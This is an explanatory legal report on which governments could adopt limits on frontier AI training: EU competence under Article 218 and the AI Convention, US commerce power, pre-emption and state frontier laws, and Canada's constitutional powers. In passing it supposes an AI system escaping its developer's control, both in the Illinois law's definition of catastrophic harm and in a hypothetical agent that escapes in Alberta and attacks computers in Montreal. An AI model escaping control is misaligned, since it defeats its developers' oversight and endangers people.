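In Opinion 2/15 (2017), the Court found that the EU could conclude nearly all of its trade agreement with Singapore without the member states. The exceptions were portfolio investment, in which investors buy shares without seeking control of the company, and a system that let investors take disputes with governments out of national courts. The EU then split the text into a trade agreement, which it concluded alone, and an investment agreement, which every member state also had to ratify.

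The Commission had argued that the treaty's own article on the free movement of capital was a "common rule" that the investment provisions would affect. The Court disagreed, holding that only rules the EU has adopted under the treaties count. Article 114 alone would therefore not give the EU exclusive power over an agreement on AI training, because the EU would need to have legislated on training.

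In a 2017 case about an international railway convention (C-600/14), the Court accepted that the EU can act alone in a field of shared competence if the Council reaches the required majority. An agreement in such a field therefore does not always have to be mixed, but governments often prefer a mixed agreement because it gives each of them a veto.

The trade agreement with Canada shows that even a regional government can exercise that veto. The Commission thought the EU could conclude the agreement alone, but in July 2016 it proposed a mixed agreement to satisfy the member states' governments. Belgium's federal government could not sign without its regions' consent, and in October Wallonia, with about 3.6 million people, refused, forcing the EU and Canada to postpone the signing summit. Wallonia agreed after receiving assurances, including a promise that Belgium would ask the Court to review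 the planned investment tribunals, and the parties signed on 30 October. Most of the agreement has applied provisionally since September 2017, although some states, including France and Italy, had still not ratified it in 2025.

### How the EU concludes an agreement

Article 218 TFEU sets the procedure:

1. The Commission recommends opening negotiations. If the agreement mainly concerns foreign and security policy, the EU's foreign policy chief does so instead.
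2. The Council authorises the negotiations, names the negotiator and may give it instructions.
3. The Council authorises the signature and can decide to apply the agreement provisionally.
4. The Parliament accepts or rejects the agreement if it covers a field in which the Parliament co-legislates, sets up bodies with their own procedures or has important budgetary implications. In most other fields it only gives an opinion, and it has no vote on pure foreign policy.
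5. The Council concludes the agreement, which then binds the EU and its member states.

The Council normally votes by qualified majority. It must act unanimously if the agreement covers a field in which an internal EU law would require unanimity, as a law based on Article 352 would.

Before the EU concludes an agreement, any member state, the Parliament, the Council or the Commission can ask the Court of Justice whether it is compatible with the EU treaties. If the Court finds it incompatible, the agreement cannot enter into force for the EU unless the parties change it or the EU amends its treaties. A government opposed to a treaty on AI training could use this procedure to delay it as well as to block it, since the Court took 22 months to deliver Opinion 2/15.

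### The EU's first AI treaty

The EU has followed this procedure for the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which the Council of Europe adopted in May 2024. Its parties commit to keeping the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The EU, the United States, the United Kingdom, Norway and others signed it on 5 September 2024.

The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision* (2024), which authorised signature of the Convention, rests on Articles 114 and 218(5). The AI Act also rests on Article 16, but in its *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) on concluding the Convention, the European Commission reasons that Article 114 is the Act's primary legal basis and that the Act and the Convention share their aims and scope. Because the Convention coincides "to a large extent" with the Act and other EU laws, the Council concluded that the EU has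 exclusive competence and that only the EU should become a party.

The Council of the European Union's *End of written procedure* (2024) records 24 votes in favour and three abstentions, without naming the abstainers. In an attached statement, Portugal argued that the Convention concerns shared competences outside Article 3(2), particularly on matters that the AI Act excludes. It added that the Convention does not fully exclude national security, since states must still respect international law and democratic institutions in that field. After the broadcasters' case, a few gaps in EU law are unlikely to defeat the EU's claim to exclusive competence over the whole Convention. Portugal's argument would be much stronger for a treaty mainly about subjects the Act excludes. No government is known to have asked the Court for an opinion.

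The governments also worried about losing influence. The Convention sets up a Conference of the Parties, which will consider amendments and recommend how to interpret the Convention. If the EU joins without its member states, it might have one vote instead of the 27 its members could have had. The Commission must therefore seek 27 votes for the EU, and if it fails, it should propose that the member states join too. In 2024 the Commission promised only to "consider other appropriate courses of action" if it failed to get the votes. France replied that it would hold the Commission to the agreed fallback. By June 2025 the Commission had accepted that fallback.

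The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026) bars the Commission from discussing or taking any position on AI activities related to national security in the Conference. The Council approved the Convention in the same decision on 21 April 2026, after the Parliament had consented in March by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions (European Parliament, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*). The EU ratified it on 15 May (Council of Europe, 2026).

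The Convention is not known to have entered into force. It needs five ratifications to do so, at least three of them from members of the Council of Europe. In October 2026, the Dutch government's treaty database (Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*) listed only the EU as having ratified. The EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, and its 27 member states, which are, do not ratify separately, so the three ratifications must come from other members, such as Norway, Ukraine or the United Kingdom.

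The Convention is a weak precedent for limits on training because, like the AI Act, it largely excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use. The Council also added a recital under which the division of powers over any future AI agreement must depend on that agreement's specific features.

### Who could sign a treaty limiting training?

Suppose several countries negotiate a treaty that bans training runs above a certain amount of compute and allows international inspectors to visit data centres to check compliance. The parties also agree to test models before sale and to stop exporting advanced chips to countries outside the treaty.

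| Part of the treaty | Who could commit Europe | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Safety tests for models on sale | The EU alone | The AI Act already governs these models |
| Export controls on civilian chips | The EU alone | Trade with non-EU countries is an exclusive competence |
| Ceiling on training models meant for sale | Probably the EU alone | The Act covers risks from their development, though it sets no ceiling |
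| Ceiling on training models that stay in the laboratory | The member states, perhaps with the EU | The Act excludes most research and testing before release |
| Inspections of company data centres | Whoever accepts the ceiling that inspectors check | Access to a building serves to enforce the ceiling |
| Limits on military and intelligence computing | The member states | National security is their responsibility |

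The fourth row would be the most disputed. The Commission could argue that a ceiling on laboratory models would "alter the scope" of the AI Act by covering activity that legislators deliberately left unregulated. Member states could answer that, because the Act excludes this activity, there is no common rule to affect. They could also cite Article 4(3) TFEU, under which the EU's action on research never stops them from acting. The member states have the better argument, at least for models trained purely for research.

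The EU could try to change this by adopting its own law on all large training runs, which would bring the subject under *ERTA*. But that law would need a legal basis, and Article 114 is a doubtful basis for regulating models that nobody sells. Nor can the EU use a treaty to give itself a power that it lacks internally. If the EU relied on Article 352, all 27 governments would have to agree to conclude the treaty.

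A single treaty with all these parts would therefore probably be mixed. Nuclear inspections already work this way in most of the EU, where international inspectors operate under an agreement that both Euratom and the states have signed. The EU could require AI companies to admit inspectors, but each government would have to decide whether to let them inspect its military computers. Ratification could take years, although the Council could provisionally apply the parts within the EU's competence.

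### Could some states join without the EU?

Finland and Germany could join a treaty that limited only military training runs, even if France and the EU stayed out. They could probably also accept limits on research models trained on their own territory. They could not promise to ban the sale of models that the AI Act allows.

Member states acting alone must still cooperate with the EU. In 2005 Sweden proposed adding the chemical PFOS to an international convention on pollutants while the EU institutions and the other member states were still working out a joint position. In 2010 the Court found that Sweden had breached its duty of sincere cooperation (C-246/07), even though the field was one of shared competence. A government that departed from a joint EU position on AI training would risk the same finding.

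If the treaty were open only to countries, the EU could authorise its member states to accept the parts within the EU's exclusive competence. It did this in 2014 for the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates the international trade in conventional weapons.

The EU can also join an agreement that some member states have not ratified. In 2023 it joined the Council of Europe's convention on violence against women, for the parts within its competence, although Bulgaria and Hungary had not ratified it. Similarly, the EU could accept an agreement's rules on selling AI models while some member states refused its limits on laboratories. Developers could then train models in the member states that had refused those limits.

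### The proposals of 2026

After the attack on Hugging Face, governments made several proposals for international oversight of AI, but none is yet a draft treaty. On 21 September 2026, Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). It calls for mandatory tests before release, independent evaluation and shared reports of serious incidents. It also asks UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene governments when AI reaches certain capability thresholds.

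Leaders of 20 countries, eight of them EU members, were the first to sign the call for international oversight of AI, along with Ursula von der Leyen for the Commission. InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026) reports that France, Italy and Poland were not among these first signatories, and that the organisers chose not to ask for a slowdown or pause. News' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) reports that Finland's Alexander Stubb would prefer a UN body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and that Norway's Jonas Gahr Støre made the same comparison.

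The appeal is not binding (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026), so von der Leyen's signature did not commit the EU to a treaty. But even non-binding texts can need the Council's approval. In 2016 the Court annulled the Commission's decision to sign a non-binding agreement on Swiss payments to newer member states because the Council had not approved it (C-660/13). A general appeal differs from an agreement negotiated with one country, but the Commission would be wise to consult the Council before agreeing to detailed commitments on testing.

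Canada wants a "technology stability board", which its AI minister, Evan Solomon, said would evaluate AI models before release (Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*). It would be based on the Financial Stability Board, whose recommendations are not legally binding. Governments could set up such a board without a treaty or ratification by the 27 EU member states, but it could not force a developer to stop training. On 3 December Solomon called the need urgent but would not confirm that the board will be created (Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026)).

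Governments, researchers and leading AI companies also met in Paris on 9 November. *Finland’s AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026) reports that they pledged to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings about serious incidents.

The EU wants a global agreement. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said in September that global rules were "really necessary" (Calea Europeană, *UE pledează pentru adoptarea unor norme globale privind inteligența artificială*). The main obstacle is the United States. In his UN speech that month, President Donald Trump rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI (Karadeglija, 2026, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*). The EU renewed its efforts in November, after Trump's opponents won both houses of Congress, and is working through the G7, the G20 and the UN, according to a *Financial Times*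 report cited by Uuk.

EU leaders discussed AI in depth in Dublin that month and will return to it on 5 February 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning*. Under Article 218, the Commission must first ask the Council for permission to negotiate a treaty, and it is not known to have done so for frontier AI.

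## How is the power divided in the United States?

The US Constitution, like the EU treaties, gives the central legislature only the powers it lists. For a law on frontier AI, the main one is Congress's power under the Commerce Clause to regulate commerce with foreign nations and "among the several States". The 50 states have a general power to legislate for health, safety and welfare that doesn't depend on a grant from the Constitution, so California can regulate AI developers unless federal law or the Constitution prevents it.

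### How far does the commerce power reach?

Congress may regulate the channels of interstate commerce, the people and things that move through them, and activities that substantially affect that commerce. Most disputes concern the third category.

In *United States v. Lopez* (1995), a student had taken a handgun to his Texas high school and been charged under a federal ban on guns near schools. The government argued that gun violence raises insurance costs and harms education, which harms the economy. The Supreme Court struck down the ban by five votes to four. It reasoned that carrying a gun is not an economic activity and that the government's argument would have allowed Congress to regulate almost anything. The EU's Court of Justice used a similar argument in *Tobacco Advertising I* five years later.

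In *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005), by contrast, the Court upheld the federal ban on cannabis against a Californian who grew six plants at home for medical use, as state law allowed. Federal agents had destroyed her plants, although she sold no cannabis and sent none across state lines. The Court held that Congress could reasonably believe that home-grown cannabis, taken together, would affect the national market it was trying to suppress.

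The Court set another limit in *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), which concerned a federal law that required most people to have health insurance or make a payment. Five justices concluded that Congress can regulate commerce but cannot force people to take part in it. The Court upheld the requirement only because a different majority treated the payment as a tax.

A federal licence to sell frontier models would fit easily within the commerce power, since developers sell access across the whole country. A licence to train them would probably fit too, even for models that nobody sells. A frontier developer buys large amounts of chips and electricity, which makes training an economic activity, and it chooses to train, so the objection in *NFIB* does not arise. Congress has long required federal licences for nuclear reactors, including those that universities use for research. A university could cite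 *Lopez* and argue that its experiment is not commercial, but the government could reply, as in *Raich*, that exempting such experiments would undermine the wider licensing scheme. Congress would not have to show that state laws differ, which is the hardest thing to prove for a training licence under Article 114 TFEU.

Requiring a licence to publish model weights might still violate the First Amendment, because some federal courts have treated computer code as speech. Congress would also have to authorise the requirement clearly. Since *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court has refused to read vague or old statutes as giving agencies powers of great economic and political importance.

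### Who can block a federal law?

Congress normally votes on a law in the same way whichever constitutional power it relies on. A bill needs a simple majority in both the House of Representatives and the Senate, and the president's signature. If the president vetoes it, two thirds of each chamber can override the veto.

The Senate's own rules also require 60 of the 100 votes to end debate on most bills, so 41 senators can block a bill by refusing to do so, a tactic called the filibuster. Those 41 could come from 21 states with about 11% of the US population, much as the 13 smallest EU states, with 9.6% of the EU's population, can block a law. Budget bills can pass by simple majority through a procedure called reconciliation, but senators can object to provisions that do not belong in a budget.

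Any member of Congress can introduce a bill, whereas in the EU the Commission normally has to propose one. US states also have less direct influence over federal law than member states have over EU law, because national ministers vote in the Council of the EU, while the governor of California, for example, has no vote in the Senate, whose members voters elect.

### Three forms of pre-emption

Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, valid federal law prevails over state law. This can happen in three ways:

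- **Express pre-emption.** Congress writes into a statute that states may not regulate something. Since 1978, for example, a federal law has barred states from regulating airlines' prices, routes and services.
- **Field pre-emption.** Federal rules cover a subject so fully that they leave no room for state law. In 1983 the Supreme Court held that the federal government occupies the field of nuclear safety. It nevertheless let California stop new nuclear plants, because the state had acted for economic reasons.
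- **Conflict pre-emption.** A company cannot obey both laws, or the state law obstructs the purpose of the federal one. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), a driver could not sue under local law over a missing airbag, because federal regulators had deliberately let carmakers choose between several safety devices.

Congress may override state laws, but it may not order states to pass laws. A 1992 federal statute prohibited most states from authorising sports betting, which New Jersey wanted to legalise. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Supreme Court struck down the statute because it dictated what laws state legislatures could make. Federal law has to regulate private people and companies directly. Congress could therefore require a developer in Illinois to test its models, but it could not require Illinois to pass a testing law or make state police inspect data centres. The EU, by contrast,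 routinely issues directives that oblige national parliaments to legislate.

### Conditions on federal money

Congress can offer states money to adopt policies that it could not order them to adopt. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court let it withhold 5% of highway funds from states that allowed people under 21 to buy alcohol. Such conditions must be clear, related to the purpose of the money, and not coercive. In *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), seven justices found coercion because states that refused to expand Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes, stood to lose all their federal Medicaid funds. Those funds often made up more than a tenth of a state's budget.

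### State laws that burden other states

Courts also read the Commerce Clause as implicitly limiting state laws, even where Congress has passed no law of its own. A state may not discriminate against businesses from other states. Under a balancing test from 1970, a court can also strike down a neutral state law if its burden on interstate commerce clearly exceeds its local benefits.

The leading recent case is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small spaces, which mostly affected farmers elsewhere because the state imports almost all its pork. Without claiming discrimination, the producers argued that a state may not in practice control business outside its borders. The Court rejected such a rule because many state laws have effects elsewhere. The producers' claim under the balancing test also failed, though the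 justices disagreed about why. Five of them thought the producers had plausibly alleged a substantial burden, so a company that can show heavy costs and small benefits still has an argument.

### From the moratorium to the executive order

In 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a reconciliation bill. It would have barred states from enforcing laws "regulating artificial intelligence models, artificial intelligence systems, or automated decision systems". The Senate removed the moratorium on 1 July by 99 votes to 1.

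Hung (2026) argues in *State Autonomy in AI Governance* that the moratorium strained the limits of pre-emption because it would have barred state laws even if they conflicted with no federal rule. This objection is serious as a matter of policy but weaker in law. Congress stopped states from regulating air fares while removing most of its own controls, and in *Murphy* the Court accepted that statute because it gave airlines a right to operate free of state rules. A court could read an AI moratorium the same way.

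A later attempt to put the moratorium into a defence bill also failed, as Moriarty (2026) recounts in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*. President Donald Trump then signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. The text, the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), contains several instructions to federal officials:

- The Attorney General must set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court.
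- The Commerce Department must list "onerous" state laws and make states that have them ineligible for certain broadband funds.
- Other agencies must consider requiring states to suspend such laws in return for discretionary grants.
- The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) must consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws.
- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, must explain when its statute overrides state laws that make developers alter "truthful outputs".

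### Can an executive order displace state law?

A president's instructions to his officials cannot override state law by themselves, because the Supremacy Clause covers only the Constitution, federal laws and treaties. The closest precedent is *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). President George W. Bush had issued a memorandum telling state courts to comply with an international judgment on Mexican prisoners. The Supreme Court held that Texas did not have to obey, because neither Congress nor the Constitution had given the president that power.

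An agency's regulation can pre-empt state law only within the authority that Congress has given the agency. Alan Butler, director of the civil liberties group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), has argued since the order that neither the president nor the FTC has the authority to pre-empt state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

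The administration replies that the order does not claim to repeal anything. In it, Trump wrote that he "must act with the Congress" to create a national standard, and that officials should check the most burdensome laws until then. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Ensures a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the task force's targets as laws that are "unconstitutional, preempted, or otherwise unlawful". On this account, the government is only asking judges to apply existing limits.

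That answer works well for the lawsuits, since a judge decides each one, but less well for the FTC. In July 2026 the agency argued in a proposed policy statement that a developer may deceive customers if it steers its model away from the accurate answers they expect, even if a state law requires this. Mondaq's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* notes that the statement is guidance, not a rule. Moriarty thinks the statement makes no real case for pre-emption. Its main example was a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination, which the state had already repealed, as Sequeira (2026) notes in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*.

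The funding condition has moved slowly. About $21 billion remains in the federal broadband programme, but by 30 September 2026 the Commerce Department had still not issued guidance on the funds covered by the order (Keith, *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*, 2026). The guidance must also identify which states are barred from the funds because of their AI laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Some Remaining BEAD Funds to be Used on New Bidding Round*, 2026). A state that lost money could argue that Congress attached no condition about AI when it created the programme in 2021, and that AI safety reports have little to do with rural internet cables. The order already responds to the second argument by requiring officials to explain how differing AI laws threaten the networks.

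Such conditions have put pressure on California over its internet rules. Dayen (2026) reported in *Trump Administration Could Nullify California Internet Protections* that the state had until 1 November to accept a $1.42 billion broadband grant, on terms that would stop it from enforcing state internet regulations for 14 years. The federal agency did not change its position after a letter from California's utilities regulator, according to Neenan (2026) in *NTIA Not Swayed by California Public Utility Letter on BEAD Conditions*. A state that accepts such terms cannot enforce its law, even though the law has not been repealed and no court has found it invalid.

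### The lawsuits of 2026

No court is known to have struck down a state AI law at the task force's request. Elon Musk's company xAI sued over Colorado's law and the Justice Department backed the suit, but on 14 May 2026 the governor signed a milder law to replace it before any judge had ruled. In August the department also backed xAI's challenge to Minnesota's ban on AI tools that create fake nude images, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026).

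In October the Justice Department merged the task force into a new Super Intelligence Task Force, which took over its staff and open cases (ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*). Challenging state laws was the old task force's sole purpose and remains part of the new body's work, which also covers criminals and foreign governments that misuse AI.

The most important case for frontier laws is xAI's challenge to AB 2013, a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data. The company, now called SpaceXAI, argues that the law violates the First Amendment by forcing it to speak. A trial judge refused to suspend the law, and the company appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that the company wants the court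 to apply "strict scrutiny", a test that few laws pass. The latest known step came in July 2026, when outside groups filed briefs opposing the company.

The administration has also stopped a state bill without going to court. In February the White House told the leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a frontier AI bill by Doug Fiefia, a fellow Republican, and the bill died in that chamber (Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026)).

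### The bills in Congress

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, worked together on a draft that would have pre-empted state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). 203 state lawmakers from 42 states opposed the pre-emption, warning that technology companies would use it to challenge many kinds of state laws in court.

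On 23 July Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which proposes audits and transparency reports for developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. Section 9(b) would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still apply general laws, protect children and regulate people who use AI.

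Trahan changed her position after the November elections. On 19 November she published an outline in which federal law would set minimum requirements and stricter state laws would still apply. The full text is not public. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Obernolte has not agreed to the changes and that Trahan may go ahead without him.

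The technology industry wants one national standard. Matt Schruers, who heads the trade group CCIA, argued on 1 December that differing state rules cost small companies most (Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). His point is fair for AI laws in general but hardly applies to the frontier laws, whose main duties fall on companies with revenue above $500 million. Fiefia, on the same panel, accepted a federal role for catastrophic risks that cross state lines but objected to a three-year freeze because "three years is a lifetime in AI".

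### What the three frontier laws require

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on frontier developers. All three cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, but most duties from January 2028 |
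| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |

A safety framework sets out how the company identifies and reduces catastrophic risks. In Illinois these are risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The law counts only harm that the model causes in one of a few ways, such as by helping someone make a biological weapon or by escaping its developer's control (Mondaq's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

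None of the three laws requires a licence or limits training. But each covers any developer whose models people in that state can use, so the laws reach well beyond state borders. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* describes the result as essentially a national framework, and notes that OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill.

### Would the Illinois law survive a challenge?

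The Illinois law is the most demanding of the three. Nobody is known to have sued over any of them. Suppose a California developer asks a federal court to block the Illinois law.

**Pre-emption.** The developer could not rely on express pre-emption, because Congress has passed no statute displacing state frontier laws. Congress also has not regulated AI safety so thoroughly that federal law occupies the field, as it does for nuclear safety. The developer would also struggle to show a conflict between state and federal law. The FTC's theory concerns laws that change what a model tells its users. Illinois requires frameworks, reports and audits, and a company can comply with these requirements and still give customers accurate answers.

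**Interstate commerce.** The law treats developers from Illinois and elsewhere alike, so the developer would have to show that the burden clearly exceeds the benefits. It could argue that it trains one model for the whole country and cannot set aside a separate version for Illinois the way a farmer might set aside pigs for California. But under *Ross*, effects in other states are a weak objection on their own. A yearly audit is also a modest cost for a company with revenue above $500 million, and it can satisfy different reporting deadlines by meeting the shortest.

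**Free speech** is the developer's best argument. Courts usually let governments require companies to publish plain facts about a product, but a framework on catastrophic risk also contains judgements on a disputed subject. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit found that California had probably violated the First Amendment by making social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. Illinois could answer that its law lets each company describe its own safety procedures and doesn't prescribe an opinion. Confidential reports to state officials would be easier to defend than published ones. A Ninth Circuit ruling for SpaceXAI would directly threaten California's frontier law, but courts in Illinois, which is in a different circuit, would not have to follow it.

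The Illinois law would therefore probably survive challenges based on federalism, but whether its publication duties survived would depend on which free speech test the courts applied. Congress could override the law more easily than a court could strike it down. Section 9(b) of the FRONTIER Act, as introduced, covers the same subjects, but Trahan's new version would probably leave the Illinois audits in place if they were stricter than the federal ones.

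### What the November elections changed

On 3 November 2026 the Democrats won both chambers of Congress. They will have at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate when the new Congress meets in January 2027, according to Lau and colleagues. They will need at least four Republican senators to end a filibuster. Trump remains president until January 2029, and overriding his veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes.

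Congress is now unlikely to pass a law that displaces state rules and puts little in their place, because Democrats generally want federal rules to be a minimum that states can exceed (National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*). A strict federal safety law is not assured either, since Trump's administration has opposed binding duties. Democrats also disagree among themselves about whether developers should need a licence.

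The executive order remains in force. Jones Walker's *AI After The Midterms, Or "What Divided Government Changes For Companies"* (2026) notes that the administration's measures did not need legislation from Congress and that the midterm elections do not rescind them. Congress can investigate those measures and withhold money for them, but a spending bill also needs the president's signature.

For now, the states can keep adding rules. If Illinois required developers to get permission before releasing a model there, the rule would stand until Congress pre-empted it or a court blocked it. Austria could not do the same, because the AI Act has already displaced most national conditions on selling such models.

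## How do Canada, Germany, Australia and the United Kingdom divide it?

Canada, Germany and Australia are federations, like the United States. The United Kingdom is not, but its Parliament has given some powers to legislatures in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. None of the texts that divide power in these countries mentions AI, so a law on frontier developers has to come under an older subject heading. As of December 2026, none of the four is known to require a licence for training or selling a frontier model.

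### Canada: trade and criminal law

Section 91 of Canada's Constitution Act, 1867 lists the subjects on which the federal Parliament can make laws, and section 92 lists those for the ten provinces. The provinces' most important power is over "property and civil rights", which covers most contracts and businesses within a province. A federal law on frontier AI would probably have to rest on the trade power, the criminal law power or the doctrine of national concern.

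Canada's federal trade power covers trade that crosses provincial or national borders, and general trade affecting the whole country. To decide whether a law falls under general trade, the Supreme Court asks, among other things, whether the law concerns trade as a whole or a single industry, and whether the provinces could achieve the same result themselves.

Two advisory opinions, which Canadians call references, show how this works. In 2011 the Court unanimously advised that Parliament could not pass a draft law putting the whole securities market under a federal regulator. Most of the draft covered brokers' daily business and share issues, which the provinces already regulated. In 2018 the Court accepted a narrower draft aimed at systemic risk, meaning dangers to the entire financial system. The provinces would keep daily supervision and could choose whether to join a common regulator.

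A law confined to catastrophic risks from frontier models would look more like the 2018 draft. But it would regulate one industry, and a company that trains a model only for its own use is not obviously engaged in trade. The EU has the same difficulty with Article 114.

A law passed under Canada's federal criminal law power must have a prohibition, a penalty and a criminal law purpose, such as protecting health or public safety. In 2020 the Supreme Court upheld a federal law on genetic discrimination under this power by five votes to four. The law prohibits companies from requiring customers to take a genetic test, or disclose the results of one, as a condition of a contract, and offenders face up to five years in prison. Quebec challenged the law, and the federal government also argued that Parliament had no power to pass it. Three of the five judges in the majority would let Parliament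 act on a "reasoned apprehension of harm", which would make it easier to uphold a law on AI risks when experts disagree about those risks. The other two upheld the law on the narrower ground that it protected health.

Parliament can also attach a licence to a criminal prohibition. In 2000 the Court upheld federal licences for gun owners because their purpose was public safety. Parliament could similarly make it a crime to train a very large model without a licence, whether or not anyone would sell the model. In 2010, however, the Court struck down many federal controls on fertility clinics because they regulated medical practice, which belongs to the provinces. A prohibition with clear exceptions would therefore be more likely to be upheld than a detailed code for running an AI laboratory. The EU has no comparable criminal law power, since it can only require member states to create certain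 offences.

#### The bill that lapsed

The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA), which the Canadian government introduced in June 2022 as part of Bill C-27, relied on both the trade power and the criminal law power. Its two purposes, set out in clause 4 as reproduced in Deeth Williams Wall's *Proposed Amendments to Part 3 of Bill C-27* (2023), were to regulate international and interprovincial trade in AI systems through common requirements for their design, development and use, and to prohibit conduct that could seriously harm individuals.

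Lawyers disagreed about whether that was enough. An article in Policy Options, a Canadian public policy magazine, called the bill a valid use of both powers. Researchers at the University of Toronto's Schwartz Reisman Institute thought these powers could limit how effectively Parliament regulated AI, and that another power would suit the task better, according to Canadian Lawyer's *Artificial Intelligence and Data Act is currently in the committee stage*. They also described the bill as "bare bones" because it left so much to later regulations.

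Mondaq's *The Demise of the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act* argues that the bill was open to challenge after a 2023 reference in which the Supreme Court found much of a federal law on environmental assessments unconstitutional. It gives the example of a computer science professor doing basic AI research at a Canadian university, over whom it says the federal government has no jurisdiction. This objection applies well to a general AI law but matters less for a licence with a high compute threshold, because very few professors could afford a training run that large.

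The bill lapsed in January 2025 when the parliamentary session ended. The government is not known to have introduced a new bill on frontier developers, although it is promoting an international board to evaluate models.

### Would a training licence be a matter of national concern?

Section 91 also lets the federal Parliament make laws for the "peace, order and good government" of Canada. Under the national concern doctrine, Parliament can use this power to take over a matter that would otherwise belong to the provinces. The courts rarely recognise such matters, because Parliament's power over them is then permanent. Those they have recognised include marine pollution and nuclear energy.

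The leading case is the Supreme Court of Canada's *References re Greenhouse Gas Pollution Pricing Act* (2021). A 2018 federal law set minimum national standards for pricing greenhouse gas emissions, through a charge on fuels and a separate scheme for large industrial plants. Saskatchewan, Ontario and Alberta each asked their own court of appeal whether the law was valid. The Saskatchewan and Ontario courts found it valid, but the Alberta court did not. The Supreme Court upheld the law by six votes to three. Bankes, Leach and Olszynski (2021), in *Supreme Court of Canada Re-writes the National Concern Test*, regard the judgment as a revision of the doctrine.

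Suppose Parliament required a federal licence for every training run in Canada above 10^25 operations. The Court would apply its test in three steps.

1. **Is the matter important enough to the whole country?** The federal government would have to show this with evidence. It could cite the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face and the dangers that developers themselves report.
2. **Is it a single, distinct matter that the provinces cannot handle?** "Artificial intelligence" would be far too broad, since it includes hospital software and school policies. "Catastrophic risks from very large training runs" is much more specific. The government would also have to show that one province's failure to act could cause grave harm in others.
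3. **Is the effect on provincial powers acceptable?** The Court weighs the intrusion on the provinces against what would happen if Parliament could not act.

The argument about provincial inability is strong. If Quebec required a licence and Alberta did not, a developer could train in Alberta, and an agent that escaped there could attack computers in Montreal. All ten provinces could agree on a common licence, but any of them could later withdraw. The majority in the carbon case accepted the same reasoning, because one province's emissions contribute to climate change everywhere.

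The evidence would be harder to provide. In 2021 all parties accepted that climate change was real and caused by people, but experts still disagree about how likely a frontier model is to cause a catastrophe. Provinces could argue that the harm is speculative and that existing criminal law covers people who misuse AI.

The third step would depend on how Parliament designed the licence. The carbon law was a "backstop" that applied the federal price only where a province's own system fell short. Canada Regulatory Review's *Supreme Court of Canada finds the Greenhouse Gas Pollution Pricing Act constitutional* explains that provinces could otherwise decide how to meet the minimum standard. A training licence could work the same way by exempting developers that already held an equivalent provincial licence. Parliament would also do well to write the safety criteria into the statute. Justice Côté,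 who dissented in part, accepted the doctrine but thought the carbon law gave the federal cabinet far too much discretion.

The other two dissenting judges, Brown and Rowe, feared that Parliament could use "minimum national standards" to enter almost any provincial field. A court that shared this fear might reject a training licence as the first step towards regulating the whole computer industry. But a licence with a high threshold would take little from the provinces in practice, because none is known to license training now. Such a licence would probably pass the test. The criminal law power still looks safer, because it does not require proof that the provinces are unable to act.

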